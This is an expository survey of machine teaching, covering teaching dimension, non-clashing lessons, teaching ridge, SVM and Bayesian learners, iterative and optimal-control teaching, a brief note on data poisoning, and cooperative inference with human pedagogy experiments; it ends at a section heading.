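Under a standard assumption about how long logic puzzles take to solve, Bhore and colleagues showed that any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially with the number of towns in the worst case, even if it only has to decide whether one example is enough. A known algorithm comes close to this limit. They also found an algorithm that is fast on large networks if every road has an end at one of a small group of towns.

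Lessons can need few examples even when they are hard to optimize. For planar graphs, which can be drawn without any edges crossing, Bhore and colleagues proved that five examples per neighborhood are always enough, or seven if the teacher may use only positive examples. Khazaliya and Kuske lowered these numbers to two and four, and showed that neither can be reduced further.

Their argument that two examples are enough removes a few towns from the graph at a time. If some town has at most four neighbors, the teacher includes it as a positive example in the lessons for its own neighborhood and those of its neighbors, which separates these neighborhoods from all the others. That leaves at most five concepts to tell apart, and Khazaliya and Kuske prove that any five concepts have non-clashing lessons of one example each. The teacher then sets these towns aside and repeats the step with the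 rest. If every remaining town has at least five neighbors, a planar graph always contains one with exactly five for which the same approach works.

A small map shows why a lesson with only positive examples can need four of them. Four towns form a ring, and a fifth in the middle has a road to each of them. The middle town's neighborhood contains all five towns, while each ring town's neighborhood contains all but the town opposite. To distinguish the middle town's neighborhood from the other four with positive examples, the teacher has to show all four ring towns. With negative examples, the teacher can identify each ring town's neighborhood by showing the one town it lacks, and needs no examples for the middle town's neighborhood.

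Two examples are always enough in a planar graph, but Khazaliya and Kuske proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether one is enough for a given selection of neighborhoods.

### When the learner does not share the convention

In the two-mushroom example, a version-space learner that sees (x₁, 0) is left with both 00 and 01. If it picks between them at random, it is right half the time. With ten mushrooms and the same code on each pair, the five examples leave 32 concepts, and a random pick is right with probability 1/32.

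A learner that starts with a guess can fail too. Suppose it assumes that both mushrooms are safe and changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. To teach 10, the teacher shows (x₂, 0), which agrees with the guess, so the learner stays at 00. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (2023) that no other assignment of single examples teaches this learner all four concepts. Both "safe" examples leave it at 00, so only two examples remain for the other three concepts.

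The learner may also use a different convention from the teacher's. The same four examples work equally well, still without clashes, if each one stands for the other concept in its row of the table, so that (x₁, 0) means 01 and (x₂, 1) means 11. But if the teacher uses the original code and the learner uses this one, the learner reaches the wrong concept every time, which is worse than guessing.

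The examples don't show which of the two codes is in use, and Fallat and colleagues argue that agreeing on one in advance could itself count as collusion. They propose a stricter rule, under which a finite class must have only one way to match the lessons to the concepts. The convention for a basket with at most one poisonous mushroom satisfies this rule, because each poisonous example fits only one concept, which leaves the empty lesson for the all-safe basket. They prove that if the rule must also hold for every finite part of a class, preference-based teaching gives the shortest lessons possible. For the two mushrooms, that again means two examples. A teacher who shows both mushrooms for every target needs no convention, because only the target fits both examples.

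## Computing lessons for learners that fit parameters

A learner that fits parameters turns examples into an answer through its fitting rule, so it needs no convention about which lesson stands for which target. The teacher has to work backward through that rule, from the target to the examples. In general this is the two-level problem, but for many learners the inner problem reduces to an equation. The derivative of the learner's error plus penalty is zero at the minimum, so the teacher can substitute the target into that equation and solve for the examples.

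### One example for ridge regression

In its simplest form, ridge regression fits a line y = θx through the origin. Given one example (x, y), the learner picks the slope θ that minimizes its squared error plus the penalty:

> (θx − y)² + λθ²

The derivative is 2x(θx − y) + 2λθ, and setting it to zero gives the learner's estimate:

> θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

The teacher wants this to equal θ*, and solves for the label:

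> y = θ*x + λθ*/x

Here θ*x is the true label, and λθ*/x is Zhu and colleagues' correction for the penalty. Suppose the target slope is 2, and both x and λ are 1. The true label, 2, gives the learner a slope of 2/2 = 1, half the target. The corrected label, 4, gives it a slope of 4/2 = 2. The teacher has to know λ to compute the correction, since a learner with no penalty would learn a slope of 4 from the same example.

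Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, show that one example is still enough when the learner has many features and a parameter for each. The teacher picks an x that points in the same direction as the target θ*. If θ* is (3, 4) and λ is 1, the teacher can show x = (3, 4) with the label 26. The true label is 25, but the penalty shrinks the parameters, so the true label would produce values slightly too small. The example carries no information about directions at right angles to x, and the penalty sets the parameters to zero in those directions. Without a penalty, many parameter lists would fit the example equally well, and the teacher would need as many examples as there are features.

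### Labels that are not true

Zhu and colleagues call a teacher honest if it must use the label that the target would give, and lying if it can attach any label to any item. The label 4 is a lie in this sense. After the lesson, the learner predicts 2 at x = 1, although the only example it has seen gives 4 there.

An honest teacher cannot teach this learner exactly. With accurate labels on any number of examples, the estimate is:

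> θ̂ = θ* · S / (S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared x values

This always falls short of θ*, though the teacher can come close by making S large. In the example above, 99 copies of the accurate example (1, 2) give a slope of 1.98. A single accurate example at x = 10 does about as well, if the teacher can use an x that large. Teaching θ* exactly at x = 10 also takes a smaller lie, a label of 20.2 instead of 20. A false label therefore helps most when the lesson must be short and x must stay small.

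Whether that justifies a false label depends on the learner. A false label does no harm to a program that keeps only the slope. Zhu and colleagues note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. A person may also remember the false example, or find out that it is wrong and stop trusting the teacher. The ridge model includes neither possibility.

### The teaching dimension of linear learners

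Liu and Zhu define the teaching dimension of a target for a given learner as the size of the smallest training set from which the learner learns exactly that target. This size can depend on the learner. If a threshold can be any real number, no finite number of examples identifies it for a version-space learner, but two are enough for a support vector machine.

Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for ridge regression and two classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each label. All three base their predictions on θ·x, the sum of the features weighted by the parameters. Some versions add a constant offset, which the learner does not penalize. In the table, ‖θ*‖² is the sum of the squared target parameters, excluding any offset. The results apply when at least one target parameter other than the offset is not zero.

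| Learner | Exact parameters, no offset | Exact parameters, with offset | Only the boundary between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | does not apply |
| Support vector machine | λ‖θ*‖², rounded up | the same, or one more | 1, or 2 with an offset |
| Logistic regression | λ‖θ*‖² / 0.2785, rounded up | the same, or one more | 1, or 2 with an offset |

Ridge regression needs a second example when there is an offset, because the penalty doesn't apply to the offset and only data can determine it. The teacher exaggerates the slope in the labels because the penalty shrinks it. To teach y = 2x + 1 with λ = 1, the teacher can show 5 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 0, where the true labels are 3 and 1. A larger target doesn't require more examples, because the teacher can exaggerate the labels as much as necessary.

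A classifier's labels can only be 1 or −1, so the teacher cannot exaggerate them. For an example labeled 1, a support vector machine's error is 1 − θ·x, or zero once θ·x is above 1. Such an example pulls the parameters in the direction of x until θ·x passes 1. For the learner to settle at θ*, the examples must pull hard enough there to balance the penalty. Measured along θ*, the penalty has strength λ‖θ*‖², and each example can contribute at most 1, because an example with a larger θ*·x has already stopped pulling. The teacher therefore needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples. With a single parameter, a target of 2 and λ = 1, this minimum is four, and four copies of the positive example x = 1/2 are enough.

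For logistic regression, the pull fades gradually as the learner becomes more certain of the label. The pull of one example along θ* is t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = θ*·x. This is small when t is small, because the example is too weak to move the learner much, and also when t is large, because the learner is already nearly certain of the label. The pull reaches its maximum of 0.2785 at about t = 1.28, so the same target of 2 takes 15 examples instead of four.

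All the labels in these two lessons without an offset are true. The teacher overcomes the penalty by repeating an example, which may be an odd lesson for a person. Liu and Zhu point out that a teacher could require more varied examples, but they did not study the drawbacks of doing so.

The values in the last column are smaller because doubling or halving all the parameters, including any offset, does not move the boundary. The teacher can therefore aim for a scaled-down version of θ*, where the penalty has little effect. For a support vector machine, the boundary is usually all that matters, since the predictions depend only on it. For logistic regression, the size of the parameters also determines how confident the predictions are, so a lesson that teaches only the boundary may leave them far less confident than they should be.

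### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner's prior has much the same effect as a penalty, and Zhu gives a method for countering it when the learner's model belongs to the exponential family. This family includes the normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions. Its members have the form:

> p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(θ·T(x) − A(θ))

T(x) is a short list of numbers computed from an example, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the learner multiplies the probabilities of n examples, the examples affect its beliefs about θ only through n and the total s = T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ), so any two lessons with the same n and s have the same effect. This also holds when the learner combines the examples with a conjugate prior, which is a prior of matching form.

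The teacher can therefore choose the totals first and the examples afterward. In the first step it looks for the n and s that minimize:

> −log p(θ* | n, s) + effort(n, s)

The first term is small when the learner gives the target a high posterior probability, and the second measures the effort of teaching the lesson. If the teacher lets n take fractional values and the effort function is convex, the whole problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. In the second step, which Zhu calls unpacking, the teacher rounds n and finds actual examples that produce the chosen totals.

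Suppose the learner has to estimate the average of a normal distribution whose variance σ² it already knows. Its prior is centered at μ₀ with variance σ₀², and the true average is μ*. Zhu shows that the best total is:

> s = nμ* + (σ²/σ₀²)(μ* − μ₀)

The second term makes the examples overshoot the target, on the side away from the prior. If the learner starts at 10, the target is 12, and the two variances are equal, the n examples should add up to 12n + 2. At a cost of 0.1 per example, Zhu's formula gives n = 4, so the examples should total 50 and average 12.5. The prior acts as one more example at 10, so the learner's estimate is 60/5 = 12. If the learner's prior variance were less than a fifth of σ², the best lesson at this cost would contain no examples.

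Unpacking is easy here because any four numbers that total 50 will do, such as 12.5 repeated four times. The learner treats the variance as known, so it doesn't infer from identical examples that the numbers never vary. If it also had to learn the variance, the teacher would have to match the total of the squares too. With three examples, a total of 3 and a total of squares of 5, the teacher could use 0, 1 and 2. For harder cases, Zhu starts with random draws from the target distribution and adjusts them to bring their totals as close as possible to the chosen ones, though this search can get stuck in a local minimum. Unpacking is harder still if the teacher has to choose real items from a fixed pool. Picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, and Zhu and colleagues mention it among the problems that simple teaching tasks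 contain.

In another of Zhu's examples, the learner estimates the shares of three categories, such as bead colors. The true shares are 10, 30 and 60 percent, but the learner's prior is equivalent to having already seen 6, 3 and 1 beads of the three colors. If teaching effort is ignored, the teacher shows thousands of beads in nearly the true proportions and overwhelms the prior. Zhu also scores lessons on a combined measure of loss and effort, where lower is better. When each bead adds 0.3 to the effort, the best lesson Zhu found has ten beads, split 0, 2 and 8, and scores 2.65. The accurate split of 1, 3 and 6 scores 4.51, and random samples of ten beads average 4.97.

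The skewed lesson is still a compromise, because moving the learner closer to the truth would take more beads than the teacher considers worthwhile. Adding the lesson's beads to the prior gives 6, 5 and 9, so the learner expects shares of 30, 25 and 45 percent. The accurate split would leave it at 35, 30 and 35 percent. The beads in the lesson are real but unrepresentative, and a learner who never sees the first color might reasonably object that the teacher hid it.

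The same method can teach several quantities at once. In three dimensions, Zhu's teacher taught the center and spread of a normal distribution with four points at the corners of a tetrahedron. The target center was (0, 0, 0) and the learner's prior was centered at (1, 1, 1), so the teacher centered the tetrahedron at (−1/4, −1/4, −1/4), again on the opposite side of the target from the prior. The lesson scored 1.69, while sets of four random points averaged 9.06.

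### Choosing each example as the learner changes

A gradient learner takes one step per example, so the teacher has to plan a sequence. Liu and colleagues (Weiyang Liu's group, a different Liu from Zhu's coauthor) have an omniscient teacher pick each example by its effect on the distance to the target. Write g for the derivative of the error on an example. Since the learner moves by −ηg, the new squared distance is:

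> ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² + η² · ‖g‖² − 2η · ⟨wₜ − w*, g⟩

The last term measures how well the step points toward the target, which Liu and colleagues call the example's usefulness. The middle term grows with the square of the step's length. They call ‖g‖² the example's difficulty, because an example the learner gets badly wrong produces a large step. A long step that points only roughly at the target can leave the learner further from it. The greedy teacher picks the example that minimizes the sum of these two terms, then observes the learner's new state and repeats.

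The teacher tends to favor easy examples early on, when errors are large. Near the target the steps are small anyway, so usefulness matters more. When Liu and colleagues taught a program to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the teacher started with clear digits and moved on to more ambiguous ones, although nobody had programmed that order.

For squared error, one can work out how fast the greedy teacher is. Suppose the teacher must use accurate labels and can construct any x up to length R. The error on an example is half the squared difference between the learner's prediction and the label, so the derivative is ⟨w − w*, x⟩x. If ηR² is at most 1, the best x has length R and points along the line from the learner's current parameters to the target. The step then goes straight toward the target:

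> wₜ₊₁ − w* = (1 − ηR²)(wₜ − w*)

Each example multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor, 1 − ηR², so the number of examples needed to get within ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε). With η = 0.1, R = 1 and a starting distance of 1, the learner gets within 0.001 after 66 examples and within one millionth after 132, twice as many.

Learning from random examples is much slower when their labels are noisy. Suppose the learner has to estimate a single average, and each label is the true value plus random noise of variance σ². The average of n labels has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so reaching a squared error of ε takes σ²/ε examples, and cutting that error a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many. Part of the teacher's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from having labels without noise. If the random examples also have accurate labels, the expected squared distance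 shrinks by a constant factor with each example, but more slowly than with a teacher, because a random direction usually has only a small component along the direction the learner needs. With 100 features and the same η and R, the learner needs about 7,300 random examples to match 66 from the teacher.

A teacher that can use any label, even a false one, can be faster still. With squared error, it needs only one example, because it can produce a step of any length by choosing a wrong enough label. For a learner with a slope of 0, a target of 1 and η = 0.1, the label 10 at x = 1 moves the slope to exactly 1.

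Liu and colleagues prove that the logarithmic rate also holds for the loss functions used in logistic regression and support vector machines, if the teacher can construct its examples. A teacher restricted to a fixed pool keeps the rate if it can blend items into new ones that produce the direction the learner needs. If it can only rescale single items, the pool must contain enough different directions, and progress is slower. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) finds that a teacher who must question the learner to find out its state also keeps the rate in most of the cases the paper considers.

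Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments used the most restricted teacher, which picks items from a pool without changing them. It still brought linear models to their targets faster than random examples did. In one comparison, they gave the learner all the examples the teacher had picked, but in random order. The learner progressed more slowly than with the teacher's own sequence, so part of the gain came from the order. They also taught the last layer of an image-recognition network, and the target was a layer they had already trained in the usual way. The speedup there excludes the work of training that target layer.

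### When the greedy choice is slow

The greedy teacher looks only one step ahead, and Liu and colleagues say that their teachers are not necessarily optimal. A brute-force search over long sequences is infeasible because a pool of 1,000 items allows 10³⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 examples.

They do give a condition under which greedy teaching is never slower than random teaching. If one learner state is closer to the target than another, it must still be at least as close after the best available step from each. Their proof compares greedy teaching with every other sequence of examples, so greedy teaching is optimal under this condition. The accurate-label lesson above meets the condition because the best step shrinks the distance by the same factor wherever the learner is.

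The condition can fail when the teacher can choose the labels only within limits. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, studied a squared-error learner with two parameters and a step size of 0.01. They limited the input x to a length of at most 1 and the labels to values between −1 and 1. They compared the greedy teacher with one that always moves the learner straight toward the target, and with the shortest teaching sequences they could find.

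| Start | Target | Shortest found | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (0, 4) | (2, 0) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (0, 8) | (4, 0) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (0, 16) | (8, 0) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

(The published table has the starts and targets the other way around, but the straight-line counts, which can be checked by hand, only fit the order given here.)

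The greedy teacher does so badly because this learner's parameters shrink quickly and grow slowly. With an example x and a label y, the squared length of w changes by about 2η(y − w·x)(w·x). This is largest when w·x is half of y, and with labels of at most 1 it cannot exceed about 0.005 per example. Shrinking has no comparable limit and gets faster as w gets longer. In the last row, the straight line from (0, 16) to (8, 0) passes about 7.2 from the origin, closer than the target is. The parameters then have to grow back to a length of 8, which takes about 2,560 of the 2,849 examples. The greedy teacher lets the parameters shrink much further, because that brings the learner closer to the target at first, and then spends most of its lesson growing them back. The shortest sequence turns the parameters toward the target while they shrink, so they hardly ever become shorter than the target.

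To find such sequences, Lessard and colleagues treat teaching as an optimal control problem, like finding the fastest route for a vehicle whose position is the learner's parameters and whose controls are the examples. For a fixed number of examples T, a solver looks for a sequence that ends exactly at the target, and the program then searches for the smallest T that works. The solver can miss solutions because the problem is not convex. Two results simplify the search. First, the teacher loses nothing by giving every example the label 1 and varying only x. Second, in a continuous version of the problem, where the learner moves smoothly instead of in steps, some fastest route always lies in a plane that contains the start, the target and the origin, so adding parameters beyond two does not make the search harder.

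The continuous version also gives a faster estimate of the lesson's length. With a learner step size of 0.001, Lessard and colleagues took about a minute to find a lesson of 1,499 examples directly, and about four seconds to solve the continuous version, which predicts a length of 1,520. However, the prediction does not directly provide the examples.

Untrue labels help here too. To move the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the shortest sequence found has 151 examples and reaches the target exactly, while the greedy teacher takes 219. A teacher limited to true labels, with the same limit on x, would need 722 examples to get within 0.001 of the target.

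A greedy teacher checks the learner's state before each example, so it can correct small deviations. Lessard and colleagues warn that when the sequence is fixed in advance, even rounding errors accumulate and move the learner away from its planned path. They suggest planning the path first and then choosing each example to keep the learner near it, as controllers for self-driving race cars do.

### Data poisoning

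An attacker who tampers with training data solves the same problem with a harmful target. Zhu and colleagues write D₀ for the original data and δ for the changes, and the attacker's problem becomes:

> minimize over δ: ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + c · ‖δ‖
>
> subject to: θ̂ = A(D₀ + δ)

The objective now penalizes visible changes instead of long lessons. An attacker can bring the slope of the ridge learner that saw 99 copies of (1, 2) from 1.98 to exactly zero by adding one example at x = 10 with the label −19.8. That example would stand out, so an attacker whose objective penalizes visibility heavily would spread smaller changes over many records. Liu and Zhu suggest that the teaching dimension measures how hard such an attack is, but it is defined for a learner that starts with no data, and a real victim usually has plenty. Zhu and colleagues propose using the same calculation for defense, by working out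 which records an optimal attacker would change so that analysts can check those first.

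## Bayesian models of teacher and learner reasoning about each other

Recursive and non-clashing teaching work only if the teacher and learner use the same convention. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes how they might understand each other without agreeing on anything beforehand. The teacher picks examples by predicting what the learner will conclude from them, and the learner interprets the examples by asking why a helpful teacher would have picked them.

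A learner who reasons this way is called pedagogic. According to Zhu and colleagues, machine teaching usually assumes a literal learner, who treats the examples as if no one had chosen them to teach it.

### Where the learner thinks the examples come from

To update its beliefs, a Bayesian learner needs to know how probable the examples would be under each hypothesis, which depends on how the examples were selected.

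Under weak sampling, items are chosen independently of the concept. A speaker who has "cat" in mind points at a random object in the room, perhaps a desk, and says whether it is a cat. The example only rules out the hypotheses that its label contradicts.

Under strong sampling, a speaker teaching the word "cat" points at a random cat in the room. If the word means h, each object that fits h has probability 1/|h| of being chosen, where |h| is the number of objects in the room that fit h. This favors narrow hypotheses, because three cats in a row would be somewhat unlikely if the word meant "animal".

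Under pedagogical sampling, the speaker picks objects that will lead the learner to "cat" and away from the alternatives. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference from random sampling with even numbers. If someone draws three even numbers at random from a list, with repeats allowed, the draws 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely. A teacher would use 2, 18, 202, because 2, 2, 2 suggests the concept is "the number 2".

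### The two equations

Shafto and colleagues write the teacher's choice of data d for a target h, and the learner's belief in h after seeing d, as:

> P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α
>
> P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) · P(h′)

The sum runs over all hypotheses h′, and P(h) is the learner's prior. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the likelihood.

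The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher optimizes. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that are true of the target. At α = 1, the teacher picks each example with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would believe in the target after seeing it. As α grows, the teacher increasingly favors the best examples. Shafto and colleagues argue that always picking the best example makes sense only if the teacher knows exactly how the learner reasons, and that otherwise it is safer to spread the choice across examples. They set α to 1 throughout.

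Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so an iterative procedure solves them together. It starts with a guess about how the teacher picks examples, computes what the learner would believe, computes which examples a teacher would then pick, and repeats until the answers stop changing. At this fixed point, the teacher's choices suit the learner's interpretation, which is in turn correct for those choices. The equations can have several fixed points, and the starting guess determines which one the procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling if the teacher can show negative examples and from strong sampling otherwise.

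### Two hypotheses and two examples

Suppose hypothesis 1 allows only item a, hypothesis 2 allows item a or item b, and the learner considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The teacher shows one item that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees item a.

If the examples are random draws from what is true, a has probability 1 under hypothesis 1 and 1/2 under hypothesis 2. The learner's belief in hypothesis 1 is:

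> 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

Now suppose a teacher with α = 1 expects the learner to reason like this. For hypothesis 1 it has to show a. For hypothesis 2 it can show b, which would give the learner a belief of 1 in the target, or a, which would give only 1/3. It therefore shows a with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who expects this teacher believes hypothesis 1 with probability:

> 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5

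A teacher who anticipates that learner has even less reason to show a for hypothesis 2, since a would now produce a belief of only 1/5 in it. The probability of showing a falls to (1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 1/6, and the learner's belief rises to:

> 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7

After m such steps the belief is (2m + 2)/(2m + 3), which tends to 1. At the fixed point, the learner takes a to mean hypothesis 1 and b to mean hypothesis 2, although a is true under both. Under weak sampling, a would not favor either hypothesis, and the belief would stay at 1/2.

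The learner's belief approaches certainty slowly, taking 49 steps to reach 99 percent. It rises faster when the teacher optimizes harder. With α = 2, the teacher's first-step weights for b and a are 1 and 1/9 instead of 1 and 1/3, so it shows a only one time in ten and the learner's belief rises to 10/11. With a very large α, the learner is nearly certain after one step.

### Cooperative inference

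Researchers later studied this recursion under the name cooperative inference. With equal priors and α = 1, it repeatedly rescales a table whose rows are examples and whose columns are hypotheses. An entry starts as 1 if the example fits the hypothesis and 0 if not. The learner's step divides each row by its total, and the teacher's step divides each column by its total. Alternating these steps is called Sinkhorn iteration. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proved that it converges for every finite table without an empty row or column.

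The recursion may not settle on good teaching, though. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, measure success by the probability that the learner picks the right hypothesis at the fixed point, averaged over the hypotheses. They proved that when there are as many examples as hypotheses, this average reaches 1 only if there is exactly one way to give each hypothesis its own example. The two-hypothesis case meets this condition because hypothesis 1 must have a, which leaves b for hypothesis 2. The case of the two mushrooms that can each be safe or poisonous does not, because two different codes work equally well. The recursion favors neither code, so the learner's probability of picking the right hypothesis stays at 1/2 whatever it sees.

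The basket with at most one poisonous mushroom shows how much α can matter. With ten mushrooms, equal priors and a lesson of one example, a literal learner who sees a safe mushroom gives the all-safe concept a probability of 1/10. With α = 1, a pedagogic learner gives it only 2/11, even at the fixed point. When one mushroom is poisonous, this teacher still shows one of the nine safe ones 45 percent of the time, so a safe mushroom is weak evidence that all are safe. A teacher who always picked the best example would show the poisonous one, and a learner who knew that would be certain that all were safe after seeing one safe mushroom. The convention that a safe example means all are safe therefore emerges from the reasoning only if the teacher optimizes strongly.

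Yang and colleagues describe ordinary machine teaching as a single step of the recursion, in which the teacher picks the best example for a literal learner. In one of their cases, the learner must identify a threshold of 1, 2 or 3, and numbers at or above the threshold are positive. Suppose the teacher can show 0 as negative and one of 1, 2 or 3 as positive. A positive 1 leaves a literal learner with one possible threshold, a positive 2 leaves two, and a positive 3 leaves all three, so the learner picks the correct threshold 61 percent of the time on average. By their theorem, a teacher and learner who reason to the fixed point always succeed. The learner takes the smallest positive number shown as the threshold, because the teacher would have shown a lower number if the threshold were lower.

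Perfect teaching also requires that some examples be impossible under some hypotheses. Suppose that in the two-hypothesis case, hypothesis 1 could also produce b, but only a hundredth as often as a. At the fixed point, a learner who sees a believes hypothesis 1 with probability 0.91 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues found something similar for a learner choosing between a straight line and a curve. Teaching could be perfect if the learner assumed that measurement errors had a fixed maximum size, but not if it assumed bell-curve errors, which can be arbitrarily large.

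Wang and colleagues report that cooperative inference is stable under small changes to the starting table. This matters because two people rarely begin with exactly the same beliefs. The drop from 1 to 0.91 is compatible with their result, but it shows that a small change near zero can have a sizable effect.

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the model to lessons given one example at a time. In each round, both sides rerun the recursion from the learner's current beliefs, the teacher picks an example, and the learner updates. Both sides have to know the learner's initial beliefs, which is difficult for a human teacher.

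### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with games in which people played the teacher, the learner or both. In the rectangle game, the concept is a rectangle on a board, and the teacher marks points as inside or outside it. Goldman and Kearns's lesson for a box would need six examples here, but the pedagogical model predicts that people will need only two. A teacher with two positive examples should put them in opposite corners, and the learner should draw the tightest rectangle around them. Negative examples should lie just outside the rectangle's edge.

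A row of three squares illustrates how such predictions arise. The target is one square or a run of adjacent squares, and the teacher labels two squares. If the target is all three, labeling both end squares as inside identifies it even for a literal learner, while labeling two neighbors as inside leaves two possible targets. A teacher with α = 1 therefore labels the ends half the time and each pair of neighbors a quarter of the time.

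If the target is the left two squares, no pair of labels identifies it for a literal learner. If the teacher marks the left square as inside and the right square as outside, the target could be the left square alone or the left two. But a teacher with the left square alone in mind has two conclusive lessons and would tend to use one of them. At the fixed point, a pedagogic learner therefore concludes that the target is the left two squares.

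The full experiment had 73 undergraduates. Eighteen taught first and then learned from examples that a teacher had supposedly chosen, 26 only learned from such examples, and 29 learned by picking their own points and finding out whether they were inside. No one in any group had an actual partner. The researchers focused on trials with two examples.

People taught much as the model predicted. After adjusting for area, 87 percent of their positive examples were in the corners of the rectangle, and 97 percent of their negative examples were in the zone nearest its edge. With two positive examples, both groups who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, but the group who picked their own points did not. With one point inside and one outside, only people who had taught first tended to draw the rectangle with the inside point in a corner, and people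 who had only learned did the opposite.

Learners who pick their own points differ from the other groups in more than their beliefs about a teacher. Shafto and colleagues also acknowledge that strong sampling predicts fairly tight rectangles around two positive points, though not as tight.

Their second experiment separates these explanations better. The concept was a range of line lengths, shown on 27 cards. Twenty-eight people chose three cards to teach it, and nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Cards drawn at random would mostly have shown medium lines.

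Another 84 people saw three lines and rated whether new lines belonged to the category. Some saw lines that earlier participants had chosen for teaching, and others saw random lines. Within each group, the researchers told half the people that a teacher had chosen the lines and the other half that the lines were random. People told that a teacher had chosen the lines generalized less broadly, whichever lines they saw. This makes sense if a teacher marks the ends of the range, because lines well beyond the examples are then unlikely to belong. Strong sampling cannot explain the difference, because the lines came from the category in both cases and only what people were told differed.

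The third experiment, with 86 undergraduates, concerned cause and effect among three variables. To show a learner how the variables were connected, a teacher could switch on two of them, one at a time, or switch on the same one twice. The pairs people chose correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97 for the three kinds of causal structure.

Learners then judged ambiguous evidence. In one case, someone switched on the same variable twice, and all three variables came on each time. That variable might cause both others directly, or it might cause one, which causes the other. A teacher demonstrating a chain could have revealed the order by switching on the middle variable, so the repetition suggests a direct cause of both. Learners who thought the person was teaching drew this conclusion, while those who thought the person was just exploring did not. In a second ambiguous case,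 even learners who did not think the person was teaching leaned toward the predicted answer.

The best place for an example depends on what the learner can perceive. In experiments by Avrahami and colleagues in 1997, people teaching categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart near the boundary chose examples away from it. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this broad pattern by modeling a learner with noisy perception.

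*Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied a more complex task, in which people taught text patterns by giving strings that did or didn't match. They gave their examples in clusters, and the order carried information. These clusters could help a learner considerably, but a model that treats a lesson as an unordered set cannot use the order.

### Showing versus doing

A demonstration can also be an example. Ho and colleagues asked whether people act differently when they want to teach a task than when they just carry it out. In their model, an observer infers the reward R from a route j by assuming that the demonstrator is simply trying to earn it. The teacher then picks routes by what that observer would infer:

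> P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other half, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. People could reach one goal by moving right and then up, or up and then right. Moving right first also looks like heading for a different goal, so the model predicts that teachers will move up first.

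For the two goals where the route mattered, people who were showing took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. They did this even though reaching a goal already reveals which one it is. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often. Ho and colleagues suggest they may have been trying to signal that they were heading there directly.

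In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and white tiles were always safe. People in the showing group knew that someone would watch them and then apply what they had learned on another grid. They visited a greater variety of safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available. They also looped back over tiles far more, averaging 1.38 revisits against 0.10 in the other group. The two groups still earned about the same.

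Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to an existing algorithm that infers rewards from behavior. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the showing routes than from the doing routes, even though its model of behavior does not include teaching. A literal learner can therefore benefit from teaching without knowing that it is being taught.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued that communicative demonstrations depend on the actor and observer both understanding that the actor means to convey something as well as perform the action. Without this shared understanding, an observer could mistake the loops for part of the task.

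### How far people take the reasoning

According to *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), models of this kind differ mainly in how many steps of recursive reasoning they include and how strongly the teacher and learner each optimize. Some stop after one or two steps, and others continue to the fixed point. Shafto and colleagues use the fixed point but stress that people might reach the same answers without explicit recursion.

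Their experiments compare the fixed point with random sampling, not with shallower versions of the same model. They are good evidence that people take a teacher's purpose into account, but little evidence of how many steps of reasoning people use. In the three-square game, for example, a teacher whose target is all three squares makes the same choices after one step as at the fixed point. In Ho and colleagues' model of showing, the demonstrator reasons only one step, about an observer who thinks the demonstrator is just doing the task. This model still fits the showing group better than a model of doing does.

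An experimenter who sees only the learner's answers would also find it hard to separate depth from α. In the two-hypothesis case, a belief of 10/11 could come from one step with α = 2 or from four steps with α = 1.

One result from the 2014 experiments suggests that people do not work through the recursion each time. In the rectangle and causal experiments, learners who had taught first showed all seven effects the model predicted, while those who had only learned from a teacher showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they would use for each concept and rely on that memory instead of reasoning it out. If so, how well people interpret a lesson may depend on whether they have taught.

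People also seem to vary in how pedagogic they are. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) used data from the colored-tile experiment to test programs that infer rewards. A program that assumed the person was teaching did no better than one that took the routes literally, even for people who were trying to teach. They found some support for explaining this result by variation among people, since a program that assumes everyone is equally pedagogic misreads many of them.

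## What learners conclude from what a teacher leaves out

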